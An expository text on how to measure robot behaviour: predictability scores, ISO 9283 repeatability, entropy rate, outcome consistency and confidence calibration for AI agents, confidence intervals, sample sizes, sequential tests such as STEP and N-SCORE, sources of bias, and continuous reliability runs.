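Evaluators cannot observe p directly in people's minds. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations of the motion that people would choose or approve, and fitting a probability distribution to them. The evaluator can then lower the probability of motions that people tend to interrupt or correct. Both estimates are proxies that researchers still have to check against people's reported surprise and their ability to anticipate the robot. The absence of a correction is especially weak evidence, because a person who does not step in may be looking elsewhere.

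### Predicting the rest of a plan

People often know a robot's goal but not how it will get there. For example, a porter may know that a hospital robot has to visit five rooms but still need to know the order. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) defines a predictability score for this case. The score is inversely proportional to the number of ways that, as far as the observer knows, the robot could still reach its goal after carrying out the first part of its plan.

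The count works well where the surroundings rule out most options. In one of the book's examples, a robot crosses a grid and cannot go backwards, and a well-chosen first move leaves only one way to finish. The count works less well for the five rooms. If the robot may visit them in any order, there are 120 possible orders at the start and 24 after any first stop. Every first stop therefore gets the same score, although some would make the rest of the route obvious.

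In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018) define the t-predictability of a plan as the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions correctly infers all the rest. They assume that people consider lower-cost plans more likely, with probabilities proportional to exp(−β × cost), where cost can be, for example, the length of the route. The constant β expresses how strictly people expect the robot to be efficient. Suppose β = 1 and the robot can visit its remaining stops in only two orders. If the routes are 10 and 11 metres long, the observer gives the shorter one a probability of 73%. If the longer route is 14 metres, that probability rises to 98%. A robot can therefore make itself easier to predict by choosing a first stop after which one route is much shorter than the others, even if the whole trip takes longer.

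Fisac and colleagues measured the predictability of a robot's behaviour online with 200 participants, after excluding 42 who had failed attention checks. Each participant saw a robot visit none, one or two of five or six targets, then clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected the robot to visit them. One version of the robot took the shortest route overall, another planned for an observer who would see one stop, and a third planned for an observer who would see two. Fisac and colleagues recorded how often the predicted order differed from the real one, and the edit distance between them, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the predicted order into the real one.

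Participants' error rate was lowest when the robot had planned for the number of stops they saw, whether that was none (the shortest route), one or two. The edit distances followed the same pattern, although the difference between the robots that planned for one stop and for two was not significant when participants saw two. Across layouts and conditions, the model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.87 with participants' accuracy.

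Those results probably overstate the benefit on an ordinary route. The experimenters started from 270 random layouts, kept those where the three versions behaved differently, and chose the 15 where the theory predicted the largest gains. The robot that planned for observers who saw two stops also looked senseless to people who saw fewer, and one participant wrote, "I want to beat this robot against a wall."

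In a second experiment, 14 people did a task that depended on predicting an autonomous robot's route. The robot visited five targets, and each participant had to steer a small remote-controlled robot to the last three before the autonomous robot reached them. Participants succeeded and followed the right order more often when the autonomous robot had planned for one visible stop than when it took the shortest route. Twelve of the 14 preferred to work with the robot that planned for one visible stop. The sample was small and came from one university community, but the layouts were a fairer mix because they included some on which online participants had predicted the shortest route better.

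By the same principle, a moving robot that can go through either of two gaps should take the narrower one, because that leaves fewer plausible paths for the rest of the trip. The narrower gap may also leave less room for error, so the robot could become more predictable but less robust.

### Repeatability of industrial arms

Manufacturers of industrial arms have measured agreement between runs for decades, under a standard called ISO 9283. The arm moves to the same position many times, and an instrument records where its tip stops. *Telerobotic Operation of Intensive Care Unit Ventilators* (2020) applies the procedure to a robot that operates a ventilator's touchscreen. The robot tapped five positions in sequence, 50 times over, and software recorded where each tap landed. For each position, one finds the average of the recorded points and the distance l of each point from that average. The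 repeatability is

RP = (mean of l) + 3 × (standard deviation of l).

If the distances average 0.04 millimetres with a standard deviation of 0.02, the repeatability is 0.10 millimetres. A smaller number is better. The formula compares the arm's stopping positions with their average, not with the position the engineer requested, so an arm that always stops five millimetres too far left can have excellent repeatability.

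Mechanical designs differ clearly on this measure. *A low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (2025) reports 2.63 millimetres for its arm over 30 repetitions of five points, compared with about 0.1 millimetres for collaborative arms with high gear ratios. The test assumes that errors are independent samples from a fixed distribution, but real robots drift. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, ran an adapted version three times on an industrial arm and three times on a standing humanoid. The arm's average displacement was 0.017 millimetres every time. The humanoid's average and spread changed noticeably between tests, even with 250 samples per test, more than the 20 to 50 the standard recommends.

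Weng and colleagues got more consistent results by rounding each estimate to one of a set of values agreed beforehand. In 200 repetitions on the humanoid, all but four gave the same result, with an error bound of 0.195 millimetres. Rounding makes the test more repeatable, so two laboratories are more likely to report the same figure, but it does not make the robot's movements more consistent.

The ISO 9283 measure of repeatability is of little use for a robot that replans. The tester gives the arm a position to reach, whereas a learned policy has to work out a position from camera images and may have good reasons to choose a different one each time. If a policy lifts a box by its left side in half of the runs and by its right side in the other half, with the two grasps 80 millimetres apart, the average position is in the middle of the box, about 40 millimetres from every grasp. The formula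 therefore gives a repeatability of about 40 millimetres, which would be terrible for a welding arm, although the robot may lift the box every time. Repeatability also does not measure whether the robot reaches for the right box, so a policy that reaches for the wrong one can still have a repeatability of 0.1 millimetres.

### Entropy rate

Some measures of regularity need neither a target position nor a task. The most common is the entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty about a robot's next state when one knows its earlier states. If a robot has possible next states with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty in bits is

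H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A floor cleaner that always turns left at a junction has an uncertainty of 0 bits there. If it turns left nine times in ten, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and if it turns left half the time, it is 1 bit. The robot's entropy rate is the average of this uncertainty over all the states it visits in a long run.

Engineers can also use the entropy rate in training. In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) subtract a multiple of it from the reward that a policy learns to maximise. On robotics and autonomous-driving tasks, the resulting policies behaved much more predictably and still achieved nearly the best possible reward. They do not claim that a low entropy rate is always desirable.

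A low entropy rate means that someone with enough past data could predict the robot, though a newcomer may not be able to. The rate also depends on how finely one measures. *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots* (Martius and Olbrich, 2018) divides a robot's possible states into small cells and shows how the entropy changes with cell size. For a noisy variable, halving the width of the cells adds about one bit to the entropy. Two robots' entropy rates are therefore comparable only if the tester measured both at the same resolution and time intervals.

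A robot that stands still also has an entropy rate of zero. Martius and Olbrich start from predictive information, the number of bits that a robot's past provides about its future, to measure the structure of behaviour that has no set task. A motionless robot scores zero because there is no uncertainty about its future, and a robot that twitches at random scores zero because its past doesn't help predict its future. A robot that walks in a varied but regular rhythm scores higher than either.

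### Do repeated runs have the same outcome?

People usually want to know whether a robot will succeed at its task again, which neither entropy nor a distance in millimetres can show. A useful set of measures comes from research on software agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026 and include GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. None of the agents controlled a robot, so their scores do not apply to robotics, although the measures may.

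The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of 165 questions that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load.

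They computed twelve metrics: four of consistency, three of robustness, three of predictability and two of safety. They use "reliability" unusually, as an umbrella term for all these scores rather than the probability of correct service over time, because they consider agents' failures and operating conditions too poorly defined to estimate that probability. They also use "predictability" unusually, to mean only whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success.

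Outcome consistency shows whether an agent that attempts the same task again gets the same result. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of its result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

The researchers average this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.8², or 0.64, and so does one that succeeds 10% of the time, because (−0.8)² is also 0.64. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score of 1. A consistency score is therefore of little use without the success rate.

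Success rate and consistency are more informative together than separately. Suppose two robots each succeed in 60% of trials. One always succeeds at six tasks out of ten and always fails at the other four, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds 60% of the time at every task, so its consistency is 0.04. The foreman can plan around the first robot's failures, as he did with the transparent bags, because he knows which tasks it will fail, but he can't predict when the second robot will fail.

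Five runs per task give only a rough estimate, which is too high on average. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score zero, but it can't succeed exactly two and a half times in five runs, and its expected score is 0.2. With 50 runs, the expected score would be 0.02. On a robot, even five runs of all 191 tasks (955 runs per model) would take almost 48 hours at three minutes per run, including the time to reset the scene.

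Other metrics compare how the agent worked. One compares how often it used each type of action, and another uses edit distance to compare the order of its actions. If a household robot fetches a cup, a plate and a fork on Monday, and a cup, a fork and a plate on Tuesday, the two days match perfectly on action types. Turning one order into the other takes two substitutions in three actions, so the sequence score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The software agents also chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Another metric measures variation in time and cost, and for a robot it could also include battery charge.

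Outcome consistency was low across all the models, including the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs differ more because these models have more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also score well because they fail consistently, since the formula gives a score of 1 to a model that fails a task five times out of five.

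Their overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. They report safety separately, because an average would hide rare disasters. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. The score grew slowly partly because most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness tests, which changed the agents' working conditions. They had little room to improve on those tests, but this does not explain their low outcome consistency.

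### Can the system foretell its own success?

A robot that attaches a confidence to each task gives its supervisor a forecast. Three measures show how good such forecasts are.

- Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of success. Of all the picks to which a robot gives 80%, about 80% should succeed. To measure it, one sorts the trials into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size.
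- Discrimination is the ability to separate successes from failures. Pair every success with every failure, and count the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. A tie counts as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.
- The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A lower score is better, although Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better.

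A robot's expected Brier score is best when it reports its true chance of success. If that chance is p and the robot reports c, its expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is smallest when c = p. The score also reflects both calibration and discrimination.

The warehouse picking robot handles all 360 cartons without failure but drops eight of the 40 transparent bags. The table compares three ways it could report its confidence.

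| Stated confidence | Average calibration gap | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% for every item | 0 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 100% for cartons, 80% for bags | 0 | 0.96 | 0.016 |
| 50% for cartons, 30% for bags | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.266 |

The forecast of 98% is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help a foreman decide which items to pack by hand. The forecast in the bottom row is far too pessimistic, but it ranks the bags below the cartons, so he could use it to pick out the bags. Being able to tell bags from cartons matters most to him, yet it improves the Brier score only from 0.020 to 0.016. When failures are rare, anyone who reports a Brier score should also report discrimination.

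Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent's average confidence may therefore roughly match its accuracy even when its confidence in a particular answer is a poor guide to whether that answer is correct.

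The agents in that study rated their confidence after finishing each task, so the scores measure how well an agent can judge completed work. That helps more with checking a report than with preventing a broken jar. A robot's forecast is more useful if it comes before the robot lifts the jar, or early enough during the movement for an alarm to stop it.

### When is variation harmless?

A robot needs to vary its behaviour to work outside a controlled cell. A welding arm that always makes the same movement fails if its part lies three centimetres off. The definition of consistency allows for some of this variation because it covers only runs under the same conditions. A delivery robot that takes the left side of a corridor because a trolley blocks the right, for example, is adapting to a different situation. In practice, however, testers can't reproduce a real scene exactly. They have to decide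 which differences to ignore, and a policy that reacts to very small ones will look inconsistent.

In reply to a broader form of the objection, Rabanser and colleagues accept that higher consistency is not always better. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas, and an agent that tries several methods may cope better with unexpected obstacles. Users who value that flexibility can leave the comparison of action sequences out of the overall score and keep it as a diagnostic. Rabanser and colleagues do not make the same allowance for variation in outcome, such as when an airline agent approves three of five identical refund requests and refuses the other two. Varied methods can also do harm when the outcome is right, because they make an agent's work harder to audit and undo.

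Outcomes may also differ for a good reason if the system reports that it is unsure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, write that an AI system's repeated conclusions should not contradict one another when it claims certainty, but that it behaves reliably if it finds its reasoning incomplete and passes the case to a person. By this rule, a picking robot that asks for help with a crumpled bag on one run and packs it on the next has not necessarily done anything wrong. It has done something wrong if it reports on both runs that the bag is certainly in the box, but the box is empty on one of them.

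Unlike a program, a robot that varies its method can also physically harm people. An arm that works alone can lift a box from the left or the right, as long as both grasps hold. If a packer works beside it, she has to know which side to keep her hands away from, and an arm that changes sides without warning can hit her even if it completes every pick.

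## How many trials are needed to know a robot's success rate?

A robot's success rate in a test is an estimate of the rate it would achieve over a very long run under the same conditions, so a robot arm that completes every pick in a test may still drop the next one. If the trials are independent and the tester scores them fairly, the estimate's likely error depends on the number of trials.

### Intervals for one robot

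Assume that a robot succeeds with the same unknown probability p in every trial, and that no trial affects another. The probability of exactly k successes in n trials is then

C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials succeed. A confidence interval works backwards from the result to the values of p that could plausibly have produced it. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true p.

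The lower limit of the exact binomial interval is the value of p at which k or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the value at which k or fewer successes would have that probability. If the picking robot succeeds in all 20 trials, the lower limit satisfies p²⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/20), or 83.2%. A robot that fails one pick in six would still pass all 20 trials in about one test out of 38, and it would fail about 67 times in a 400-pick shift.

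A common textbook formula adds and subtracts 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) from the observed rate p̂. After 20 successes in 20 trials it gives 100% plus or minus zero, which is absurd. The Wilson interval avoids this by using the spread that each candidate value of p would produce, instead of the spread at the observed rate. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

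| Result | Observed rate | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83.9–100% | 83.2–100% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 38.7–78.1% | 36.1–80.9% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50.2–69.1% | 49.7–69.7% |
| 392 of 400 | 98% | 96.1–99.0% | 96.1–99.1% |

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The Wilson interval does so about 95% of the time on average and is usually a little narrower. Either will do for most purposes. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many trials. Even after a full shift of 400 picks, the picking robot's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 16 per shift, and 400 picks are too few to measure failures that occur once in a million picks.

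### Comparing two policies

Developers often want to know whether a new policy is better than an old one. Both measured rates then contain chance error, so the test has to be larger. Its size depends on two choices. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good policies, and testers usually set it at 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and 80% is a common target. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the number of trials for each policy is approximately

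n = (1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)².

To tell a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time, a tester needs 356 trials of each, or 712 in all. At three minutes per trial, that takes about 36 hours for one task. Telling 60% from 80% takes about 82 trials per policy, and telling 60% from 90% takes about 32.

Few laboratories test on that scale. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that laboratories usually run 10 to 60 trials per setting, because someone has to reset the scene after each one. With 50 trials per policy and success rates near 50%, two policies' true success rates must differ by about 28 percentage points for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten trials per policy, they must differ by about 60 points. A 20-point improvement in a ten-trial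 test is therefore weak evidence of any real improvement.

In one experiment by Snyder and colleagues, a robot had to put a carrot on a plate, sometimes with distracting objects nearby. It succeeded in 68 of 100 trials when distractions were less common and in 59 of 100 when they were more common. The difference was not statistically significant, and they calculate that confirming a gap of that size would take up to 500 trials per condition. So 100 trials per condition were too few to tell whether more frequent distractions lower the robot's success rate.

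### Stopping a test early

An ordinary significance test limits false positives to 5% only if the tester fixes the number of trials in advance and calculates the result once. That limit no longer holds if a tester plans 356 trials per policy, sees after 40 that one policy is far ahead, and decides to calculate the significance then and stop if the p-value is below 5%.

A tester who checks repeatedly for significance and stops at the first significant result is more likely to get a false positive, because a lucky streak can end the test before later trials offset it. If two policies are equally good, one check gives a false positive 5% of the time, two evenly spaced checks about 8%, five 14% and ten 19%. With no limit on the number of checks, a false positive will almost certainly occur eventually. The same problem arises when a tester adds ten trials because the first 50 came close to significance.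 Snyder and colleagues confirmed in simulation that Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates, exceeds its 5% false-positive limit when applied repeatedly as results come in.

A sequential test lets experimenters check the results repeatedly by spreading the 5% risk of a false positive over all the checks. Snyder and colleagues propose one such test, called STEP.

1. The tester chooses a maximum number of trials per policy, such as 50, and a total false-positive rate, such as 5%.
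2. The program divides that rate evenly among the trials, so each adds 0.1 percentage points to the permitted risk.
3. For each trial number, the program lists every possible score, such as 11 successes against 4 after 15 trials each. It calculates how likely each score would be if the policies were equally good, and repeats the calculation for many shared success rates because the tester does not know the true one.
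4. The program marks as many scores as possible as stopping points while keeping the total risk so far within its limit. Scores that equally good policies would rarely produce use up little of the risk.
5. The tester runs one trial of each policy at a time and stops on reaching a marked score. If the trials run out first, the tester reports that the test reached no decision.

The program does all these calculations before the robot moves. In a towel-folding test, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and another in 92%. STEP would have identified the better one after 19 trials of each. In a test on cleaning up a spill, where the rates were 28% and 80%, it would have needed eight trials of each. A tester who is unsure how many trials will be necessary can set a high maximum without delaying the decision much. Raising the maximum from 50 to 500 delayed the towel-folding decision to trial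 23 and the spill decision to trial 13.

STEP's reported saving of up to 32% is relative to other sequential tests. Across three simulated tasks combined, it needed 392 trials per policy, while another sequential test needed 578. The saving over a test with a fixed number of trials depends on how much the policies' success rates differ. It was 62% for the towel task and zero for the carrot task, where STEP used all its trials without reaching a decision.

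### Scoring partial progress

If two policies both fail, that pair of trials adds no information to a test that counts only successes, even if one robot nearly finished and the other never moved. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a sequential test called N-SCORE that also accepts partial scores between 0 and 1.

The method resembles a bet on the new policy. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each pair of trials, the stake X becomes

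X × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)),

where r₁ is the new policy's score, r₀ is the old policy's score, and ξ is the fraction of the stake that the tester risks. The program sets ξ before each pair from the earlier results. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore look after every pair, stop when the stake reaches 20, and still keep false positives to 5%.

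Suppose ξ stays at 0.5. Each time the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, the stake grows by half, so eight such pairs in a row are enough. If both fail, the stake stays the same. But if the tester scores progress, and the new policy completed five of six steps while the old one completed two, the stake grows by a quarter even though both failed.

Snyder and colleagues applied the method to existing results from Toyota Research Institute. For five simulated tasks, the original design used 2,000 trials. STEP, which counts only successes, would have used 1,280, and N-SCORE with partial scores would have used 598, 70% fewer than the original. For five tasks on real robots, the original design used 500 trials, STEP would have used 376, and N-SCORE would have used 286. An older method called WSR would have used slightly fewer, 260, so most of the reduction on those robots came from the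 partial scores rather than the new test.

Partial scores measure something somewhat different from success rates. A policy that regularly gets an item as far as the edge of the box can have a higher average score than one that packs more items but fails early in its unsuccessful attempts. Partial scores may help a developer decide which policy to keep training, but a customer still needs to know how many orders go out complete.

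### The Toyota study of large behaviour models

The Toyota results come from *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). A large behaviour model is a policy first trained on demonstrations of many tasks. The Toyota team trained such models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then trained them further on one task at a time (fine-tuning). It compared the fine-tuned models with policies trained only on that task.

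The team ran about 1,800 trials on real two-armed robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The tasks on real robots ranged from placing a kiwi fruit in the centre of a table to coring and slicing an apple. For each task and condition, the team tested each policy 50 times on real robots and usually 200 times in simulation.

The design guards against several kinds of bias. The evaluators ran trials in bundles, recreating the same starting arrangement for every policy in a bundle. A transparent image of the intended scene, laid over the live camera view, helped them put the objects back in place. They ran the policies in random order so that a change in the light would not always favour the same one. They also did not know which policy they were running, so they could not unconsciously give their favourite an easier start or a more generous score.

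A second group of people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials, including some from earlier rounds. They disagreed with the original score in 2.3% of cases, or about one in every 50. Errors at that rate hardly matter when the difference in success rate is 30 percentage points, but they could account for a difference of two points.

Across tasks, the fine-tuned models did better than the single-task policies in simulation and on real robots. They also reached the same performance with three to five times less data for the new task. Differences on individual tasks were much harder to establish. Even with 200 trials per policy, the fine-tuned model was significantly better under ordinary conditions on only three of 16 simulated tasks seen in training.

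The Toyota team warns that its intervals leave out an important source of noise, because they describe only one trained copy of each policy, and training the same policy again might give a different result. The team also did not limit the overall chance of a false positive across the tasks in a chart. If each of 16 independent tasks has a 5% chance of showing a false difference, the chance of at least one false difference is 56%. The combined result is therefore stronger evidence than the result on any single task.

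The team aimed for success rates near 50% by making the tasks hard enough, because two policies that nearly always succeed, or nearly always fail, are difficult to tell apart. The absolute success rates therefore do not show how well these robots would do in a kitchen.

### Paired comparisons

Running two policies from the same starting arrangements removes differences in difficulty from the comparison. Only the arrangements where exactly one policy succeeds then help to show which is better. *SuperSuit* (Chen, Wu et al., 2026) used this method to compare two ways of controlling a robot's arms while it stacked crates. On one set of 20 arrangements, the first policy succeeded in eight and the second in none. If the policies were equally good, each would have had an even chance of being the one that succeeded in each of those eight, and the chance of the same policy succeeding in all eight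 would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%. The paired test gave a clear result with 20 trials per policy. Another comparison in the same study, with eight successes against six, was inconclusive.

*RoboArena* (2025) extends pairing to many laboratories. Evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings, run two policies double-blind, and record which did better. More than 600 comparisons produced a ranking of seven policies. According to *RoboColosseum* (2026), the network covered seven academic institutions, and its rankings matched an exhaustive reference ranking better than rankings from conventional single-site tests did.

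The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking. It gives each policy a strength. If two policies have strengths a and b, the first wins with probability a/(a + b), so a policy with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four on average. The program chooses the strengths that best fit all the recorded results. Two policies can therefore be ranked against each other even if no laboratory has compared them directly.

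Varied tasks and rooms make the ranking more relevant to unstructured environments, but they also make it harder to tell why a policy lost. A loss in one laboratory could be due to the lighting, the objects or the wording of the instruction. *RoboColosseum* notes this weakness, and also that RoboArena used only one type of robot arm. A ranking also does not show whether any policy is good enough to use. In *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks, the best of five policies succeeded in only 28% of trials.

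### When trials are not independent

The intervals and tests above assume that each trial is a fresh, independent draw from the conditions of interest. In the towel-folding test, Snyder and colleagues used five starting arrangements, ten times each. If the arrangement largely determines whether the robot succeeds, the tenth trial from it adds little to the first. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

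n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of trials per arrangement and ρ is the correlation between results from the same arrangement. With ρ = 0, the 50 trials count in full. With ρ = 0.3, they are worth about 13.5 trials, and with ρ = 1 they are worth five. The test still gives good evidence about those five towel positions, but much less about towels in general. A tester who wants to know about towels in general should use 50 positions once each.

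Trials that share a camera, gripper, room or operator are not independent. If a worn finger pad makes one robot drop things, 100 trials on that robot mostly measure the effect of that pad. If one person resets every scene and tends to place the mug with its handle facing the gripper, the measured success rate mostly reflects that placement. More trials with the same equipment and person narrow the confidence interval but don't remove the error. Testers need to vary the robots and operators, and to report how many of each they used.

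Trials of one trained policy also share the effects of its training run. In Kshirsagar and Rypkema (2026), *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price*, three copies of one policy learned from the same data to pick up a simulated box and put it in a circle. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they saw the data. Their success rates over 195 scenes were 2.6%, 5.1% and 11.8%. The Wilson intervals for the worst and best copies, 1.1–5.9% and 8.0–17.1%, do not overlap. A tester with only one copy could have greatly overestimated or underestimated the training method's success rate, however many trials they ran.

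Picking the best result biases the estimate upwards. During training, developers save copies of a policy, called checkpoints. If three checkpoints each have a true success rate of 50% and a developer gives each 20 independent trials, the best of the three will score about 59% on average. Chen and colleagues reported the best of three checkpoints in this way and acknowledged that this raises the reported rates, but their intervals do not correct for it. Developers can avoid the bias by using one set of trials to choose a checkpoint and a new set to measure its success rate.

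### Successes by accident

A trial can also meet the success criterion without the robot having done the task. Kshirsagar and Rypkema ran their test in simulation software released by the Toyota team, on a task that the Toyota paper's evaluation did not include. In five of the 200 scenes, the box started directly above the target circle, and the software recorded a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful.

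A policy that did nothing would therefore have scored 2.5%. This bias would matter little for a robot that usually succeeds, but these policies rarely succeeded. The weakest of the three copies had ten recorded successes in 200 scenes, and half of them were accidents. Kshirsagar and Rypkema removed the five scenes and watched a recording of every remaining success. Every benchmark should include a run with a policy that keeps the robot still, which is an easy way to check for this kind of error.

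Judging a trial only by its final scene also hides mistakes the robot made earlier. Yang and colleagues show a simulated robot that first dropped a milk jug short of a bin and put the wrong object, an orange, in the bin. It later completed the task, so the trial counted as a success. Their software also records wrong grasps and unintended collisions so that a developer can find such trials.

The time limit can change a score too. When the Toyota team had robots turn a mug the right way up, the real robots succeeded more often than the simulated ones. In the real trials, the evaluator decided when to stop, while the simulation stopped after a fixed time. Applying the simulation's time limit to the real trials lowered their success rate to a similar level.

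Such differences make it risky to compare percentages from different papers. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands. One paper counted a grasp as successful if the hand held the object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another required only half a second in simulation. A third measured the error when the robot's own controller predicted it had reached the goal, so the system being tested helped determine its own score.

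### A repetition rule for response robots

A standard can set a pass mark instead of requiring an estimate of the success rate. ASTM International publishes standard tests, developed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for response robots, which do jobs such as searching collapsed buildings or inspecting suspected bombs. In these tests, the robot repeats a task such as crossing an obstacle. Under the usual rule, ten repetitions without a failure count as evidence, with 80% confidence, that the robot's reliability (its success rate per repetition) is at least 80%.

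The rule is stricter than it needs to be. A robot with a true success rate of 80% has a 10.7% chance (0.8¹⁰) of completing ten repetitions without a failure, so ten straight successes give 89.3% one-sided confidence that the success rate is at least 80%. Eight straight successes would give 83.2%. For the same 80% target, a tester could also allow one failure in 20 repetitions, which gives 93.1% confidence, or three in 30, which gives 87.7%.

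Short tests often reject good robots. A robot with a true success rate of 90% passes the ten-repetition test only 35% of the time. It would pass the 30-repetition version 65% of the time, while a robot with a true success rate of 80% would pass only 12% of the time. The extra repetitions are worthwhile if wrongly rejecting a robot is expensive.

The calculation assumes that the team gets one attempt. If a team may start again after each failed test, a robot with an 80% success rate has a 43% chance of passing at least one of five ten-repetition tests. This is a form of the repeated-looks problem, and a tester can prevent it by recording every attempt. Ten crossings of the same obstacle also come from one setup, so they are weak evidence of how the robot would perform on rubble of a different shape. When a person drives the robot, the result also depends on the driver's skill.

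### What to report

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend that researchers describe their experimental conditions, use several metrics besides success rate, analyse the results statistically and describe how the robot fails. Combined with the sources of error above, their advice gives a minimum list for any test report:

- **Conditions:** the robot, the objects, the range of starting arrangements, the time limit and the success criterion, as well as who reset the scenes and whether they knew which policy was running.
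- **Statistics:** the number of successes and trials, an interval, and the rule for ending the test, together with the number of distinct arrangements and trained copies and the method of choosing checkpoints.
- **Other metrics:** partial progress, time taken, and errors such as grasping the wrong object.
- **Failures:** a description of what went wrong, including trials that met the criterion by accident.

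Some papers from 2026 follow much of this list. Chen and colleagues give success criteria, time limits and Wilson intervals, and do not treat a difference of one success in 20 as meaningful. However, they trained only one copy of each policy. Kshirsagar and Rypkema published the result of every trial and trained three copies of their main policy, but tested them on a single task.

Practice across the field is less consistent. Snyder and colleagues wrote in 2026 that robot evaluations often have only 10 to 60 trials and often omit any statement of statistical validity. Abuelsamen found a stated number of trials in only 70 of the 113 papers, of which 13 dated from 2026. The survey may have missed the number in some of the other 43, but readers cannot calculate even the simplest interval for a paper that omits it.

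## How is reliability measured over hours, days and years of use?

A robot that passes a well-designed set of trials may still stop working during its first week of use. Testers reset the scene after each trial, but a robot in use starts each task with the scene as the last task left it. To measure reliability over longer periods, testers let the robot work, record when it fails or needs help, and calculate its mean time between failures (MTBF). The result depends on which hours and which events they count.

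### What separate trials miss

Separate trials hide gradual changes in the scene. If a tester refills the picking robot's bin before every pick, the robot never has to pick the last few items wedged in the corners. Small errors can also add up. A robot that places every carton two centimetres too far to the left may run out of room in the box, even though each placement would pass on its own.

Trials are also too short to show wear. Reflex, a Brooklyn company that makes wheeled humanoid robots, wants their wires to withstand at least 20 million bends, according to the Hindustan Times. A wire that bends once every three seconds would reach that number after about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years at 2,000 hours a year. Twenty trials of three minutes each would bend it only 1,200 times.

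Most trials end long before the battery runs down, but a mobile robot that works all day has to return to its charger. Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016), in *The STRANDS Project*, describe navigation as a major influence on how long their indoor robots could run, because a robot stuck near an obstacle may be unable to reach its charging station.

A failed attempt can also leave a robot in a state from which it cannot continue its plan, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*. Suppose half of the picking robot's failed picks jam its gripper. In separate trials, a jam counts as one failure because the tester clears it before the next trial, but in continuous work the robot stops until someone clears it. The robot still succeeds in 98% of trials, but one pick in 100 jams the gripper, so at 50 picks an hour it works for about two hours on average before it stops.

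### Continuous runs

Tommoro Robotics (2026), in *Habilis-β*, proposes a test that keeps the robot working for a fixed time, typically one hour:

1. The robot repeats the same task, and the tester resets the scene only when the robot cannot go on without help.
2. If the robot does not finish a task within a set time limit, the tester records a timeout and resets it.
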